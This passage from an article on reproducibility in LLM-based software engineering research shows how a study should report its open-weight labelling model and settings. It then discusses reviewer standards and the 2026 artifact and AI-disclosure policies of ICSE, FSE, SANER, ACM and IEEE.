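| The package contains every prompt, response, command and test result. The API returned only summaries of the reasoning. | Others can regrade the work after OpenAI retires the snapshot, but can't study the full reasoning. |

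In the second study, the researchers run an open-weight model themselves to label 4,000 commit messages as bug fixes or other changes.

| Statement | Comment |
|---|---|
| We used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The package lists checksums for its parameters, tokenizer and prompt template, and our university archive holds a copy. | The copy protects against a changed or deleted download, and the checksums show that it is the same model. |
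| The model ran in FP32, without quantisation. | Rounding differences will rarely change a token. |
| It ran on one Nvidia A100 GPU under vLLM with batch-invariant kernels. The package includes a container image with the software. | A team with the same equipment should get identical text. |
| We used greedy decoding so that others can regenerate the labels. | Authors should say when they chose temperature 0 for repeatability, because it can lower quality. |
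| Each request contained one message and the instructions in the appendix, with no solved examples. | Authors have to say whether their prompts included examples and, if so, how they chose them. |
| We labelled the messages on November 9, 2026. A second run on another type of GPU changed 9 labels. | Other teams know to expect a difference of about 0.2%. |
| Two authors independently labelled 300 random messages. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 between them, and 0.72 between the model and the labels they agreed on. | Alpha measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Krippendorff treats values from 0.667 to 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. |

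The last line matters because another team could regenerate the wrong labels as easily as the right ones.

### How much should reviewers demand?

Baltes and colleagues tell reviewers to look for "reasonable efforts" to make a study reproducible, a principle from the Empirical Standards of SIGSOFT, ACM's software engineering group. Reviewers should not accept a study whose authors made no such effort, but they should not reject one for missing an impossible goal, such as identical output from a hosted model. If a paper omits the model version, reviewers should usually ask for a minor revision.

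That remedy works only if the authors kept a log. Authors who called an alias and saved no responses can't recover the version during revision and can only report that it is unknown.

Others would hold LLM studies to the same standard as any other empirical work. After their attempts to repeat earlier studies failed, Angermeir and colleagues called for stricter evaluation of artifacts and more robust study designs. The maturity scale in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* is even stricter, because no study of a hosted model could reach its upper levels. Florian Angermeir and Davide Fucci worked on both the repeats and the guidelines, so the two sides overlap.

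The argument for holding all studies to one standard is that a result nobody can check is weak evidence, whoever is to blame. Reviewers also disagree about what is "reasonable". But a strict rule would exclude most studies of the strongest models, which many programmers use every day, and researchers would have little to tell those programmers.

The strict standard is right for everything that researchers control. They can log a hosted model's name, save its responses and repeat their runs. Whether they should use a hosted model at all depends on its role in the study. Baltes and colleagues accept that researchers may study an opaque product, but say that they must fully disclose their scientific instruments. A hosted model is the product in a benchmark study, but it is the instrument in a labelling study, and researchers outside the provider can't disclose how it works.

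Taken literally, this principle would rule out hosted models as annotators and judges, but elsewhere Baltes and colleagues only recommend comparing hosted models with open ones. A sensible compromise is to expect studies to use an open-weight annotator when it labels about as well as the hosted one on a sample checked by people.

### What conferences and journals required in 2026

The main conferences asked for much less than the guidelines do. ICSE 2027's *Call for Papers*, for submissions due in June 2026, makes sharing artifacts the default. Authors who don't share must justify it, but sharing isn't a condition of acceptance. The call has no rule on model versions, saved responses or repeated runs.

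Its instructions also conflict. The call lists verifiability among five review criteria and says one reviewer will check any attached artifacts. Under the conference's open science policies, that check is optional, and reviewers are asked to trust the authors' reasons for withholding data and not to let its absence influence the review. A reviewer could therefore mark down a paper for explaining too little, but not for withholding its data.

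Baltes and colleagues want versions, settings, dates and sample prompts in the paper itself, which can be difficult under page limits such as ICSE 2027's ten pages including appendices. If space runs out, they prefer moving details to the supplementary material over omitting them.

FSE 2027, another leading software engineering conference, asks in its *Call for Papers* for a replication package or a comment on why one is not possible or desirable. The call welcomes replication papers but has no reporting rules specific to LLMs either. At ICSE, artifact badges are voluntary and come after a paper is accepted. According to ICSE 2027's *Call for Artifacts Submissions*, authors who want a badge for validated results need a peer-reviewed publication that reports the repeated study.

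Publishers' rules on AI cover journals as well as conferences. According to SIGCSE TS 2027's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, ACM requires authors to describe in the methods section any AI they used in the research, including for code, data and analysis. It no longer requires them to disclose AI help with writing. SANER 2027's *Call for Papers* tells authors to follow both ACM's policy and that of IEEE, the other large publisher in the field. The IEEE rule that ICSE quotes concerns AI-generated text, which does not affect whether anyone can repeat the experiment.

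### Have the guidelines changed practice?

Nobody has yet shown that the guidelines have improved reporting. The best baseline is the 177 ICSE papers, of which 50.3% reported inference parameters such as temperature. Williams notes an improvement over the three years, but nearly all of those papers predate the full guidelines.

The guidelines show signs of uptake in teaching. ESEIW 2026 (2026), a group of events on empirical software engineering, scheduled a half-day tutorial on them for October. Participants were to practise with the checklist and with an agent skill, a set of instructions that helps an AI agent apply the guidelines. The organisers also invited them to point out gaps. The tutorial shows interest in the guidelines, but its participants probably already cared about reproducibility.

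In 2024, Wagner and colleagues suggested a better test, which is to count how many published studies follow the guidelines. About 175 papers from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share that report inference parameters. ICSE 2025 alone had 102 papers on LLMs, so two later conferences would probably supply enough. A rise would not show that the guidelines caused it, because authors may be reporting more for other reasons. Once some conferences adopt the checklist, comparing them with similar ones that haven't would be more convincing.
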